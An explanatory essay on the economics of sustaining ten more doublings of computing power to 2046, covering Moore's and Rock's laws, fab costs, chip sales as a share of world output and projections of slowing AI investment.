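# Whether capital and skilled labour can sustain ten more doublings of computing power

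## What ten more doublings would require

Computing power has grown exponentially since the early 1960s, multiplying by a roughly constant factor each year. The usual shorthand for this growth is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip (the tiny switches that carry out its calculations) doubles about every two years. Ten more doublings at that pace would run from 2026 to 2046 and multiply computing power by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

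Ten more doublings of computing power would depend partly on physics, electricity and, for artificial intelligence (AI), training data. They would also require money for chip factories and data centres, and enough scientists, engineers and construction workers to improve the chips and put up the buildings. *Moore on Moore*, an essay in the chip-history newsletter The Chip Letter, notes that people have written little about the economics behind Moore's law, even though Moore himself thought economics was central to it.

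### Where the two-year doubling comes from

Gordon Moore ran the research laboratories of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, when a trade magazine asked him for a ten-year forecast. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on one piece of silicon makes each one cheaper, because they share the price of the silicon and its package. Past a certain point, complicated chips fail so often in manufacture that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore observed that this number had been doubling roughly every year and expected it to keep doing so for a decade, reaching 65,000 in 1975. He also expected the cost of making a component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970.

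The original forecast was also for about ten doublings, but in half the time considered here. It concerned the chip with the lowest cost per component, not the densest chip that anyone could build.

The forecast held up well. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, which together explain a 640-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called circuit and device cleverness, which mostly meant removing unused space from the layout. Little unused space remained, and Moore expected at most another factor of four from this source. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s.

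Twenty years later, Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, found that the slowdown he had forecast had come at once. He had expected it later because he knew Intel was preparing denser memory chips, but those chips never went on sale. The Chip Letter traces the popular doubling time of 18 months to Dave House, an Intel colleague of Moore's, who reasoned that chips were gaining faster transistors as well as more of them. Over twenty years, doubling every year multiplies computing power by about a million, doubling every 18 months by about ten thousand, and doubling every two years by 1,024.

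Doubling in two years means growing about 41% a year, since 1.41 times 1.41 is roughly 2. Each such doubling is one generation.

### Four measures of computing growth

Moore complained mildly in 1995 that people had stretched the name "Moore's Law" to cover nearly every trend in the chip industry that forms a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Four of those trends matter for the next twenty years, and they have very different slopes. The recent figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI: the training figure from *Trends in AI* (2026), the price figure from its study of chip purchases, and the installed-compute figure from its data on chip production.

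| Measure | What it counts | Growth per year | Years to multiply 1,024 times at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Switches on a single chip | 1.41 times (the two-year doubling) | 20 |
| Price-performance | Computation that a dollar of hardware buys | 1.49 times since 2023 | 17 |
| Installed compute | Total capacity of the AI chips available for use | 3.3 times since 2022 | 6 |
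| Largest AI training run | Total operations spent on training one frontier model | 5 times since 2020 | 4 |

One of these measures can double without the others. Engineers could double the transistors on a chip while its price also doubled, and a dollar would buy no more computation than before. Price-performance could double while buyers halved their spending, and the world would add no more capacity than the year before. A training run can grow because a developer uses better chips, more chips, or the same chips for longer, but also because it takes a larger share of the world's chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so taking a larger share could add to growth for a few years, but not for anywhere near twenty.

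Installed compute is the measure on which the question of money and people turns, because it is the thing the world has to build, house and replace. The other measures come in where they would change the answer. (Epoch counts dedicated AI chips only, so its totals leave out phones, laptops and ordinary servers.)

Epoch AI converts all AI hardware into equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia processor that was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It estimates that about 16 million of these equivalents were running at the end of 2025, after the stock of chips sold tripled that year. In May, Epoch thought another tripling was likely in 2026, which would bring the total to nearly 50 million. Ten doublings from there would bring it to about 50 billion, or several for every person alive.

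Installed compute is currently growing far faster than the required doubling every two years, but it is uncertain whether growth can average 41% a year until 2046, once the present boom has cooled. The boom has already cooled somewhat. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

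A boom of this kind would allow slower growth later. If installed compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year for four more years, it would be 39 times larger by 2030, and the remaining 26-fold increase by 2046 would need growth of only about 23% a year. But the purchases needed in the final years would be roughly as large whether the growth came early or late, because chips bought in the late 2020s will have worn out or gone out of use long before 2046.

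### From dollars to installed compute

The amount of compute that buyers acquire in a year equals the dollars they spend times the compute that each dollar buys. Comparing one year with another, the growth factors multiply:

growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

If spending rises by a fraction *s* and price-performance by a fraction *g*, the amount of compute bought is multiplied by (1 + *s*)(1 + *g*). This is true by definition as long as price-performance means the average over what people bought.

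In Epoch AI's quarterly data, buyers spent about $120 billion on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. Spending in 2025 was therefore 1.63 times the 2024 level, and the average dollar bought 91% more performance. Together, these increases gave buyers about 3.1 times as much compute as in 2024 (1.63 × 1.91).

The same rule roughly accounts for the growth of training runs. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5 times a year. Multiplying that by the yearly gain in computation per dollar, 1.49 times, gives 5.2, close to the measured growth of 5 times a year. The close match is partly luck, because the two series start in different years. Still, about three quarters of the growth, measured in logarithms, comes from higher spending and only a quarter from cheaper computation. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth in training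 compute since 2010 to higher spending.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing by a factor of 1.6. Performance per dollar grows more slowly than performance per chip because newer chips cost more. Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at about 5.5 times its launch price, so Epoch AI estimates that it provides about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

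The identity describes purchases, and purchases are a flow. Installed compute is a stock, made up of everything bought within the working life of the hardware. Suppose that chips last *L* years and that the compute bought each year, *C*, grows by a constant fraction *c*. Then the stock *K* is this year's purchases, plus last year's, and so on back through *L* years:

*K* = *C* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*L*−1)), where *r* = 1/(1 + *c*)

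As long as the lifetime and the growth rate stay constant, the sum in brackets is constant too, so the stock is a fixed multiple of the latest year's purchases and grows at the same rate. With a life of five years and growth of 41%, the multiple is about 2.8. A delay between buying a chip and switching it on lowers the stock at any moment, but a constant delay does not change the growth rate.

How long AI chips last is disputed, but it hardly matters at today's growth rates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted for ever. The sum above gives a share of 84% at growth of 2.5 times a year. At one doubling every two years the share falls to half, so lifetimes will matter more as growth slows.

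Slower growth lowers the bill because it makes the stock larger relative to annual purchases. If hardware lasts five years, the stock is about 1.65 times annual purchases when it grows 2.5-fold a year, and 2.8 times when it grows 41% a year. Moving from the faster rate to the slower one therefore lets the stock grow 1,024-fold while annual purchases grow only about 600-fold. That cuts the final bill by around 40%, less than the saving from needing one fewer doubling. For the same reason, if the compute bought each year stopped rising, the stock would still triple, from 1.65 to 5 times annual purchases, before retirements matched new deliveries.

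### The required spending

Leave that discount aside and the calculation becomes short. Over twenty years price-performance multiplies by (1 + *g*)^20, where *g* is its yearly improvement. Spending has to supply whatever is missing from the factor of 1,024:

spending multiple = 1,024 / (1 + *g*)^20

A convenient starting point is AI capital expenditure of about $1 trillion a year. This is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and factories. Epoch AI expected it to approach that rate in 2026, and the analyst firm TrendForce forecast $957 billion for nine large cloud companies alone, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. All amounts below are in today's dollars.

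| Yearly gain in price-performance | Spending must rise | Growth in spending per year | Annual bill in 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 times | 41% | $1,024 trillion |
| 10% | 152 times | 29% | $152 trillion |
| 20% | 27 times | 18% | $27 trillion |
| 30% | 5.4 times | 9% | $5.4 trillion |
| 41% | about 1 time | about 0% | about $1 trillion |

One trillion dollars is almost 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. With no progress in price-performance, ten doublings would cost nearly ten times the world's present output every year. If price-performance improved by 10% a year, they would still cost more than all of it. At 20% they would cost about a quarter of today's output, and at 30% about a twentieth. The world economy will be larger by 2046, so the last two costs would be a smaller share of output, but the first two would still be unaffordable.

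The answer therefore depends much more on *g* than on how much investors are willing to spend. Around the middle of the table, each extra percentage point of yearly improvement, sustained for twenty years, cuts the final bill by about 15%. Doubling the amount the world can afford therefore has the same effect as raising *g* by only about four points. If *g* stayed at the 49% a year that Epoch has measured since 2023, ten doublings would require only about a third of present spending. However, three years of data are a weak basis for a twenty-year projection.

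The value of *g* also has to cover all spending on compute, but the best measurements cover only chips. Epoch AI warns that chip prices leave out the substantial cost of servers, networks and data-centre buildings. Suppose, for illustration, that chips are half of the bill and the compute they provide per dollar improves by 41% a year, while the compute supported by each dollar of the other half improves by only 20%. Ten doublings over twenty years would then require no increase in spending on chips, but the whole bill would rise about 14-fold, nearly all of it for the other half. The effect is general, since over twenty years the costs that fall most slowly come to dominate the total.

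### Capital, labour and four views of the limit

People have to produce the improvement in price-performance that the table takes as given. Ten more doublings would therefore require capital for chip factories (fabs) and data centres, as well as skilled labour, above all the researchers and engineers who keep improving the technology. Moore's 1975 breakdown of the sources of progress shows why their work has no natural end. When the gains from clever layout ran short, progress had to come from larger chips and finer lines, and both needed engineers to reduce defects and sharpen the printing process.

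These costs overlap, because the price of a chip covers part of the cost of the fab that made it and the engineers who designed it. Capital and research labour also trade off, so if a shortage of researchers lowered the yearly gain from 30% to 20%, the capital needed in 2046 would be five times as large. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so its owners have to commit money and construction crews a full hardware generation before they can use it.

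Four views compete on whether the world can pay.

- Factory costs outrun revenue. Moore argued in 1995 that the cost of chip plants was rising much faster than the industry's sales, so that finance would come to set the pace of progress.
- AI investment slows around 2030. Epoch AI reasons that once the leading AI companies have absorbed most of the available chips, they could keep up their recent growth only by more than doubling capital expenditure every year, which would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically.
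- Computing pays for its own growth. Better chips widen the market, and the larger market pays for the research and factories behind the next chips, a loop that The Chip Letter puts at the centre of Moore's law.
- Research effort is the limit. Research effort is spending on research divided by the wage of skilled workers, in other words the number of researchers that the money could employ, and on this view each doubling takes more of it than the last, until the supply of capable people gives out even if the money does not.

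## The case that factory costs outrun revenue

By 1995 Moore had seen engineers overcome so many physical obstacles that he no longer liked to predict where progress in chips would stop. He had come to worry more about cost. He argued to specialists in lithography, the technique of printing circuit patterns onto silicon with light, that chipmakers would soon be unable to afford all the progress engineers could make.

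### The argument of 1995

When Intel fitted out its first factory in 1968, a piece of equipment cost about $12,000, whether the company was buying furnaces, an evaporator or a lithography machine. Moore expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years of his talk. That would be a thousandfold rise in just under thirty years, or a doubling about every three years. The new tools handled about as many wafers (the silicon discs on which fabs make chips) an hour as the tools of 1968, but the wafers had grown from two inches across to eight, which gave them sixteen times the area. The cost of equipment per square inch of silicon had therefore risen about sixtyfold.

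More expensive tools and extra layers of circuitry raised the price of the whole plant. Moore used as his benchmark a balanced fab, one with the right mix of machines to process 5,000 wafers a week. Fabs then under construction would cost more than $2 billion each, and he expected work on the first $3 billion fab to begin by 1998. Chipmakers were also committing this money early, because they were building the newest plants while engineers were still developing the process that would run in them.

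None of this had made chips expensive. Moore pointed out that a memory chip with more than four million transistors sold for less than a single transistor had in 1960. But a company had to pay for a whole fab before it could sell any chips from it, and the capital required was growing much faster than the industry's sales. In the past, chipmakers had covered the difference by raising yields (the share of chips that work) and keeping their machines busy, but Moore saw little room left to improve either.

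Sales also could not grow fast enough to close the gap for long. Moore plotted chip sales against gross world product and extended the line. Sales were about 0.1% of world output in 1986. On that trend they would reach 1% by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025, and would equal the entire world economy by the middle of the century. To stay on the line, the industry had to outgrow the world economy by 12% or 13% every year. Moore drew the line to show that growth had to slow, and wrote that a share much above 1% would surprise him.

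Moore had some grounds for drawing the line so steeply. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, puts chipmaking's share of American output at 0.13% in 1975, 0.26% in 1985 and 0.70% in 1995. The 1% ceiling had much less support. Moore argued that the great industries of the past, such as cars, had never come near 1% of world output, but this looks like a mistake. Carmakers built about 50 million vehicles in 1995. Even at $10,000 each, they would have been worth $500 billion, or 1.6% of gross world product.

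### Rock's law

According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, Moore credited Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board, with observing that the cost of building a fab doubles every four years, or grows about 19% a year. Ten generations take twenty years, so at that rate the cost would double five times and a fab would cost 32 times as much.

Under Rock's law, computing can keep getting cheaper even as total spending on it rises steeply. Suppose that ten generations put 1,024 times as many transistors on each wafer, that each fab processes as many wafers as before, and that computing power rises in step with transistors. The same number of fabs would then produce 1,024 times the computing power for 32 times the capital. Capital cost per unit of computing would fall by 16% a year, which is a 19% annual gain in price-performance. If every other cost per unit fell at the same pace, ten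 doublings of computing power would raise a $1 trillion annual bill to about $32 trillion.

Some forecasts were steeper. Lo (2008) describes a "second law" in *Why Quantum Information Processing*, introductory notes for a physics course, under which fab costs double with every generation of chips. On that basis, a fab might cost about $40 billion by 2010, roughly a tenth of the chip market's yearly sales. To reach that from Moore's $2 billion in 1995, costs would have had to double about every three and a half years.

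### Ten generations later

The argument can be tested directly against the years from 1995 to 2015, which span ten two-year generations. Processor transistor counts doubled about ten times in that period, from 5.5 million in Intel's Pentium Pro, which went on sale in 1995, to about 5.6 billion in the company's 18-core Xeon server processor of 2015. A little of this thousandfold increase came from the later chip being about twice the size.

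Memory did less well. Moore expected 64-megabit memory chips to go on sale in 1995 or 1996. The standard large memory chip of 2015 held 8 gigabits, which is 128 times as much, or only seven doublings. Cost may have been part of the reason, but memory makers also faced a physical problem, because each bit needs a tiny capacitor that is hard to shrink.

The table compares actual sales and fab costs with the two trends. All amounts are in nominal dollars, and the shares assume gross world product of about $31 trillion, $48 trillion, $75 trillion and $117 trillion.

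| Year | Chip sales | Share of gross world product | Share on Moore's line | Cost of a leading fab | Cost under Rock's law from 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $144 billion | 0.46% | 0.3% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 2005 | $228 billion | 0.48% | 1% | $3 billion | $11 billion |
| 2015 | $335 billion | 0.45% | 3% | $10 billion | $64 billion |
| 2025 | $792 billion | 0.68% | 10% | $20 billion | $360 billion |

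The sales figure for 1995 comes from RCR Wireless' *1996 SEMICONDUCTOR SALES OFF, BUT GROWTH PREDICTED FOR '97*, the figure for 2005 from Semiconductor Digest's *’05 Global Chip Sales Peak at $227.5B* (2006), the figure for 2015 from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Top $335 Billion in 2015* (2016), and the figure for 2025 from Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Led Boom to Turn Chips Into Trillion-Dollar Industry* (2026).

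The fab costs are rougher. The 1995 figure is Moore's, and the 2005 figure is the price of a plant that Intel announced in Arizona that year. The 2015 figure comes from a forecast in McKinsey's *Moore's law*, published before that year, that the next state-of-the-art fabs would cost $10 billion or more. The 2025 figure is a round number. Conversable Economist puts the cost of an advanced fab at more than $10 billion, and Fab 18, which the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC opened in 2020, cost about $17 billion.

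Moore was right that fab costs would grow faster than chip sales. Between 1995 and 2015 the cost of a leading fab rose about fivefold, or 8% a year, while chip sales rose 2.3-fold, or 4% a year. The cost of a single fab rose from 1.4% of the industry's annual sales to 3%.

Rock's law, however, failed badly. Fab costs doubled about every nine years, less than half as often as the law required, and no fab cost close to $64 billion in 2015. The $40 billion fab forecast for 2010 was not built either, and the market did not reach the $400 billion that the forecast assumed. It was just under $336 billion in 2014, a record at the time according to the Semiconductor Industry Association.

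The sales column is the strongest evidence against Moore's conclusion. He thought that the industry would reach a limit of about 1% of world output and that progress would then slow. Instead, the industry's share stayed just below half a percent for twenty years, and processor makers still delivered ten doublings.

Because 1995 was a peak year, starting the comparison there makes revenue growth look slightly slower than starting it a year later. RCR Wireless reports that sales fell 8.6% in 1996, to $132 billion. Even measured from 1996, sales grew by only about 5% a year, still well below the growth in fab costs.

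### How chipmakers paid, and what they could do again

Larger wafers were the oldest remedy for rising factory costs. A machine that handles a larger wafer makes more chips per pass, so the plant's price can rise without raising the cost of each chip. Flamm cites an estimate that the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon rose 5.5% a year between 1983 and 1998, more than doubling over the period. Yields also improved, so he takes the cost of a square centimetre of working silicon as roughly constant. On that assumption, a new process that halved the area of each transistor also halved its cost. This happened about every three years, which is equivalent to a fall of 21% a year.

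After 1995 the industry enlarged its wafers one more time, from 200 to 300 millimetres, which gave each wafer 2.25 times the area. The price of a fab rose fivefold between 1995 and 2015, but if a 2015 fab processed as many wafers as Moore's, its cost per unit of silicon rose only about 2.2-fold.

McKinsey reported that industry road maps projected the next increase in wafer diameter, to 450 millimetres, by 2018. No chipmaker has made the change. Equipment makers would have to redesign nearly every machine in the fab for a handful of customers. Even if they did, another 2.25-fold gain in area would offset less than five years of cost growth under Rock's law.

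Toolmakers also made their machines faster, which they had not done between 1968 and 1995. The best deep-ultraviolet lithography machines now handle about 300 wafers an hour. Printing finer patterns then required extreme-ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength and needs a far more complicated machine. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines. In 2021 it sold them for an average of about €150 million, some 2.5 times the average price of its deep-ultraviolet models, and they printed fewer wafers an hour. Chipmakers buy them because one extreme-ultraviolet exposure can replace several deep-ultraviolet ones.

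Starting from Moore's figure of $12 million, the price of the most expensive tool has doubled about every six years, compared with about every three years before 1995. Making tools faster is probably the remedy that can be repeated most often, since engineers can keep speeding up a machine for years after it first goes on sale. Part of the gain is lost whenever tools switch to a new kind of light source.

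Chip companies also reorganised themselves. In 1995 a typical chip company designed its products and ran its own fabs. The alternative is a foundry, a company such as TSMC that makes chips to other firms' designs. Conversable Economist, drawing on a study by Brian Albrecht and colleagues, explains why this saves money. A foundry's customers have busy periods at different times, so its machines stand idle less often, and it spreads the cost of developing each process over all of them. Foundries let Nvidia, Qualcomm and Broadcom use the newest manufacturing technology without owning a fab.

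This change reduced a kind of waste that Moore had not considered when he worried that manufacturers had no more inefficiency to remove. He was thinking of efficiency inside one company's plant, but most of the remaining waste came from duplication between companies. The industry can pool its demand only once, however, and most designers of advanced chips have already given up their fabs or never had any.

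The last remedy was for fewer companies to own factories. McKinsey calculated that moving from 32-nanometre to 22-nanometre chips raised typical costs by about 40% for fabrication, about 45% for process development and up to 50% for chip design, and concluded that fewer companies would be able to pay for the next steps. That proved correct. More than twenty companies made leading-edge processors and other logic chips at the start of the 2000s, and three do so in volume today: TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

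If a market stays the same size while the number of firms falls from 24 to 3, average revenue per firm rises eightfold, enough to cover three doublings of fab cost. A further fall from three firms to one would cover only about one and a half more doublings, or six years of Rock's law. It would also create a monopoly, which could raise chip prices and undo part of the gain in price-performance expected from the fab.

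Together these remedies kept the industry's total spending under control even as each fab became harder to afford. SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, publishes worldwide sales of chipmaking machines, and dividing these by chip sales gives the share of revenue the chip industry spends on new equipment. That share was 17% in 2004 and 14% in 2005, based on the figures in *Global Semiconductor Equipment Sales Reported Down in 2005*. SEMI (2016) reported equipment sales of $36.5 billion for 2015, or 11% of chip sales, and SEMI (2026) reported $135.1 billion for 2025, or 17%.

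The share moves up and down with the business cycle and shows no clear upward trend over two decades. Moore's claim that costs outrun revenue is therefore true of the single fab and, since 2004 at least, not obviously true of the industry. (Equipment sales leave out buildings, which are a smaller part of the cost of a fab.)

Even so, new factories take up a large share of revenue at the leading chip manufacturers. Conversable Economist reports that TSMC typically spends 30% to 50% of its revenue on new plant, and has to commit the money years before it knows what demand will be. Total chip sales overstate the money available to such companies, because they include the full price of Nvidia's chips, and the foundry receives only part of that price.

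### Past the 1% mark

Chip sales have now exceeded Moore's ceiling after three decades below it. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), which collects the industry's shipment figures, expects sales of $1.80 trillion in 2026 and $2.60 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Those sales would be about 1.5% of gross world product in 2026 and 2% in 2027. WSTS attributes the growth to investment in AI infrastructure and wider use of AI in devices and advanced computing.

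Few people in the industry expected chip sales to grow this fast. In December 2025 WSTS (2025) forecast sales of $975 billion for 2026. In February the industry association still expected 26% growth, according to Bloomberg. By the middle of the year sales had reached $702 billion, and WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) raised the full-year figure to $1,655 billion. That is 85% above the estimate WSTS made a year earlier. If forecasts for the next twelve months can be this wrong, a forecast of chip revenue for 2046 can only be a range.

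Memory chips account for about four fifths of this year's increase in chip sales, in large part because of higher prices. EconoTimes gives memory sales of $1.02 trillion, up 345%, and logic sales of $465 billion, up 55%. If memory sales had stayed at their 2025 level, the whole industry would have sold about $1.0 trillion of chips, or 0.8% of gross world product, which is slightly below the Moore's mark it has now passed.

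For now, revenue is growing faster than factory costs. A $20 billion fab is about 1.1% of this year's chip sales, a smaller share than Moore's $2 billion fab was in 1995. Equipment spending is also rising much more slowly than chip revenue. In July SEMI (2026) forecast equipment sales of $165.9 billion for 2026, 9% of the latest estimate of chip sales, and $229 billion for 2028. This is partly because higher prices raise revenue at once, whereas a chipmaker needs years to build and equip a fab.

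### Rock's law carried to 2046

The same reasoning can run forward for twenty years. Suppose that chipmakers spend a constant share of their revenue on fabs, that each fab processes a constant number of wafers, and that engineers deliver ten more doublings of computing power per wafer. The number of fabs that the industry can afford then rises with its sales and falls with the price of a fab:

growth in computing power produced per year = 1,024 × growth in chip sales ÷ growth in fab cost

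Under Rock's law, the last term is 32 over twenty years. If fab costs instead keep rising at the 8% a year seen since 1995, it is 4.7. The table starts from sales of $1.80 trillion in 2026 and gives the result in doublings. Its amounts are in 2046 dollars, and the shares assume that gross world product keeps growing by about 4.5% a year in nominal terms, reaching nearly $300 trillion by 2046.

| Growth in chip sales per year | Chip sales in 2046 | Share of gross world product | Doublings if fab costs follow Rock's law | Doublings if fab costs rise 8% a year |
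|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3.3 trillion | 1.1% | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| 6% | $5.8 trillion | 1.9% | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| 10% | $12 trillion | 4% | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 15% | $30 trillion | 10% | 9.0 | 11.8 |

Sales grew by just under 6% a year between 1995 and 2025. If that continued and Rock's law held, by 2046 the industry could afford only a tenth as many new fabs each year as it can now. Each fab would be far more productive, so total output would still double almost seven times, about three short of ten. To reach ten, sales would have to grow as fast as fab costs, at 19% a year, and would come to about $58 trillion in 2046, nearly a fifth of everything the world produces. This calculation supports Moore's objection, even if his figure of 1% was too low.

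If fab costs keep rising at the rate they actually have so far, the shortfall nearly disappears. Sales growth of about 8% a year would support all ten doublings and bring chip sales to just under 3% of gross world product. That is a large share for one industry, but probably not much larger than the car industry's in 1995.

Historical evidence supports 8% better than 19%, though the 8% already includes the effect of savings that chipmakers cannot easily repeat. Larger wafers in the early 2000s reduced the number of machines needed for a given amount of silicon, and one big foundry can fill a large fab that several smaller firms would each have struggled to fill. Without new savings of this kind, the same spending might add less output than it did before.

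Fab costs are also partly a choice. Companies build enormous fabs because they make chips more cheaply, and if money became scarce they could build smaller ones and accept a somewhat higher cost per chip. The equipment limits how small they could go, because a balanced fab needs at least one of every machine, including an extreme-ultraviolet machine. As the price of the most expensive machine rises, so does the price of the smallest fab that makes economic sense.

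The more immediate uncertainty is the starting point. If sales fell back to the $1.0 trillion they would have reached this year without the surge in memory, and only then resumed growing, every entry in the last two columns would fall by about 0.8 of a doubling. Chip sales would then have to grow by about 11% a year from that lower level to pay for all ten doublings, even if fab costs rose by only 8% a year.

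## The case that AI investment slows around 2030

AI accounts for much of the recent jump in chip sales, so chipmakers' new revenue depends on AI companies continuing to buy. Engineering limits alone would probably not stop those purchases this decade. In an earlier study, Epoch AI examined electricity, chip manufacturing, training data and communication delays within large training systems, and found that training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. The study left open whether anyone would invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Several arguments made since then conclude that investment cannot keep growing at this rate much beyond the end of the decade.

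### The price of the largest training systems

*Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay by Vladimir Nesov on the forum LessWrong, compared the systems companies had built or planned for training their largest models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The largest systems of 2024 had about 100,000 of the faster H100s and cost $4 billion to $5 billion. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 still faster Blackwell chips in 2026, at a cost of $22 billion to $28 billion. From 2022 to 2026, the computing power of the largest system rose about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year.

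Better price-performance accounted for only a factor of about 1.4 a year in this growth. The rest came from spending, which rose by a factor of 2.35 a year between the 2024 and 2026 systems. At that rate a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. He thought nobody would pay $770 billion unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, spending on the largest system would level off, and its computing power would grow only as fast as price-performance. Nesov calculated that repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years, until about 2050.

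Readers of the essay objected that Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make, so AI companies could get much more compute for the same money by designing their own, as Google does. Nesov replied that avoidable margins make up at most 60% of the cost of a training system. Eliminating them would multiply compute per dollar by 2.5, a one-time gain equal to less than three years of growth at 1.4 times a year.

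The argument therefore depends on how much AI companies can earn. Nesov estimated from today's technology giants that a product mildly useful to everyone can bring in around $100 billion a year. He thought a company with that revenue could pay for a new 5-gigawatt system every two years, with each system costing $200 billion including the buildings. If AI could do a large part of the world's paid work, the market would be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year.

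Revenue has since risen quickly towards the lower of these marks. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue grew roughly fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026, to over $47 billion. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February.

Nesov's newer projections still include a slowdown, but a milder one. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) projects that the computation used in the first and largest stage of training will grow 15-fold between 2026 and 2028, then 11-fold in the three years to 2031. Annual growth would fall from a factor of about 3.9 to about 2.2, still far above the factor of 1.4 needed to double every two years.

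### How long the leading labs can outgrow the world

A single company's computing power can grow faster than the world's stock of chips as long as the company can take over chips from other users. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the leading labs have been growing this way. OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's stock only tripled in 2025.

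Epoch's illustration starts with two labs that together use 20% of the world's AI compute, close to its estimate of 15% to 20% for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world triples its own, they outgrow the world by a third each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

Their share is 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. Before the end of the sixth year it would pass 100%, which is impossible.

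In practice the labs would probably run into trouble earlier, because other companies have reserved much of this compute under long contracts, and Google, Meta and xAI want to expand their own AI work. Buying out other users is also expensive. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in 2025.

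Once the two labs use nearly all the available compute, they can quadruple their own each year only if the world's total quadruples too. The required annual growth in spending is then four divided by the annual gain in price-performance. If price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year. If it improves 1.3-fold, which Epoch uses as the longer-run average, spending would have to rise 3.1-fold.

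Even if AI capital expenditure only doubled every year, it would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030 and $128 trillion in 2034, more than the whole world produced in 2025. Epoch therefore makes such growth conditional on economic growth speeding up first.

This argument does not depend on investor sentiment, because no lab can use more than all of the world's compute. The date is much less certain. If the two labs' compute outgrew the world's by 15% a year instead of 33%, they would take eleven and a half years to use all of it, and Epoch itself warns that the recent data are too sparse to establish a stable trend.

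### Longer waits between investments

Investors do not know what a model trained with a thousand times more compute would earn. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that they will therefore expand in steps of perhaps tenfold, putting products on sale after each step and checking the returns before they pay for the next. (In GATE, an economic model of AI automation, the best policy is to invest $25 trillion at once, but Epoch thinks real investors are far more cautious.)

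Each step also takes longer than the one before. A small developer can rent chips that already exist, whereas a very large one has to wait for someone to build the data centre, the power plant and eventually the fab. Epoch estimated these lead times for different amounts of investment by a single lab:

| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
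| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies can reserve hundreds of chips for a customer within days. Meta needed about six months to add 10,000 A100s to one of its clusters. A chipmaker that upgrades a fab waits 12 to 18 months for equipment, much of it from ASML, and then must install it and raise the yield. American fabs begun between 2010 and 2020 took around two and a half years to build, and Epoch added time for permits and preparation to reach its estimate of four to five years.

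From the top of the table to the bottom, investment rises ten-thousandfold and the lead time rises by four to five years, or roughly one year for every tenfold increase in investment. Epoch applied this rule to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was multiplying it by about 2.2 each year. If that trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. After accounting for longer lead times, Epoch moved the date to about 2035.

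The lead time would be only about two years longer at a trillion dollars than at $15 billion, but the total delay comes to five years because the longer waits accumulate over successive rounds of investment. Growth would still be rapid on the delayed path, since the value of OpenAI's compute would have to rise by about 52% a year for ten years to reach a trillion dollars by 2035.

### How fast companies have built

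The best-known counterexample is Colossus 1, which xAI completed in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. Epoch raised this case against its own argument and accepted that lead times might lengthen by as little as four months per tenfold increase. Some of xAI's speed is hard to copy, because it put its first chips in an existing factory building and, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, may have installed gas turbines before it had permits.

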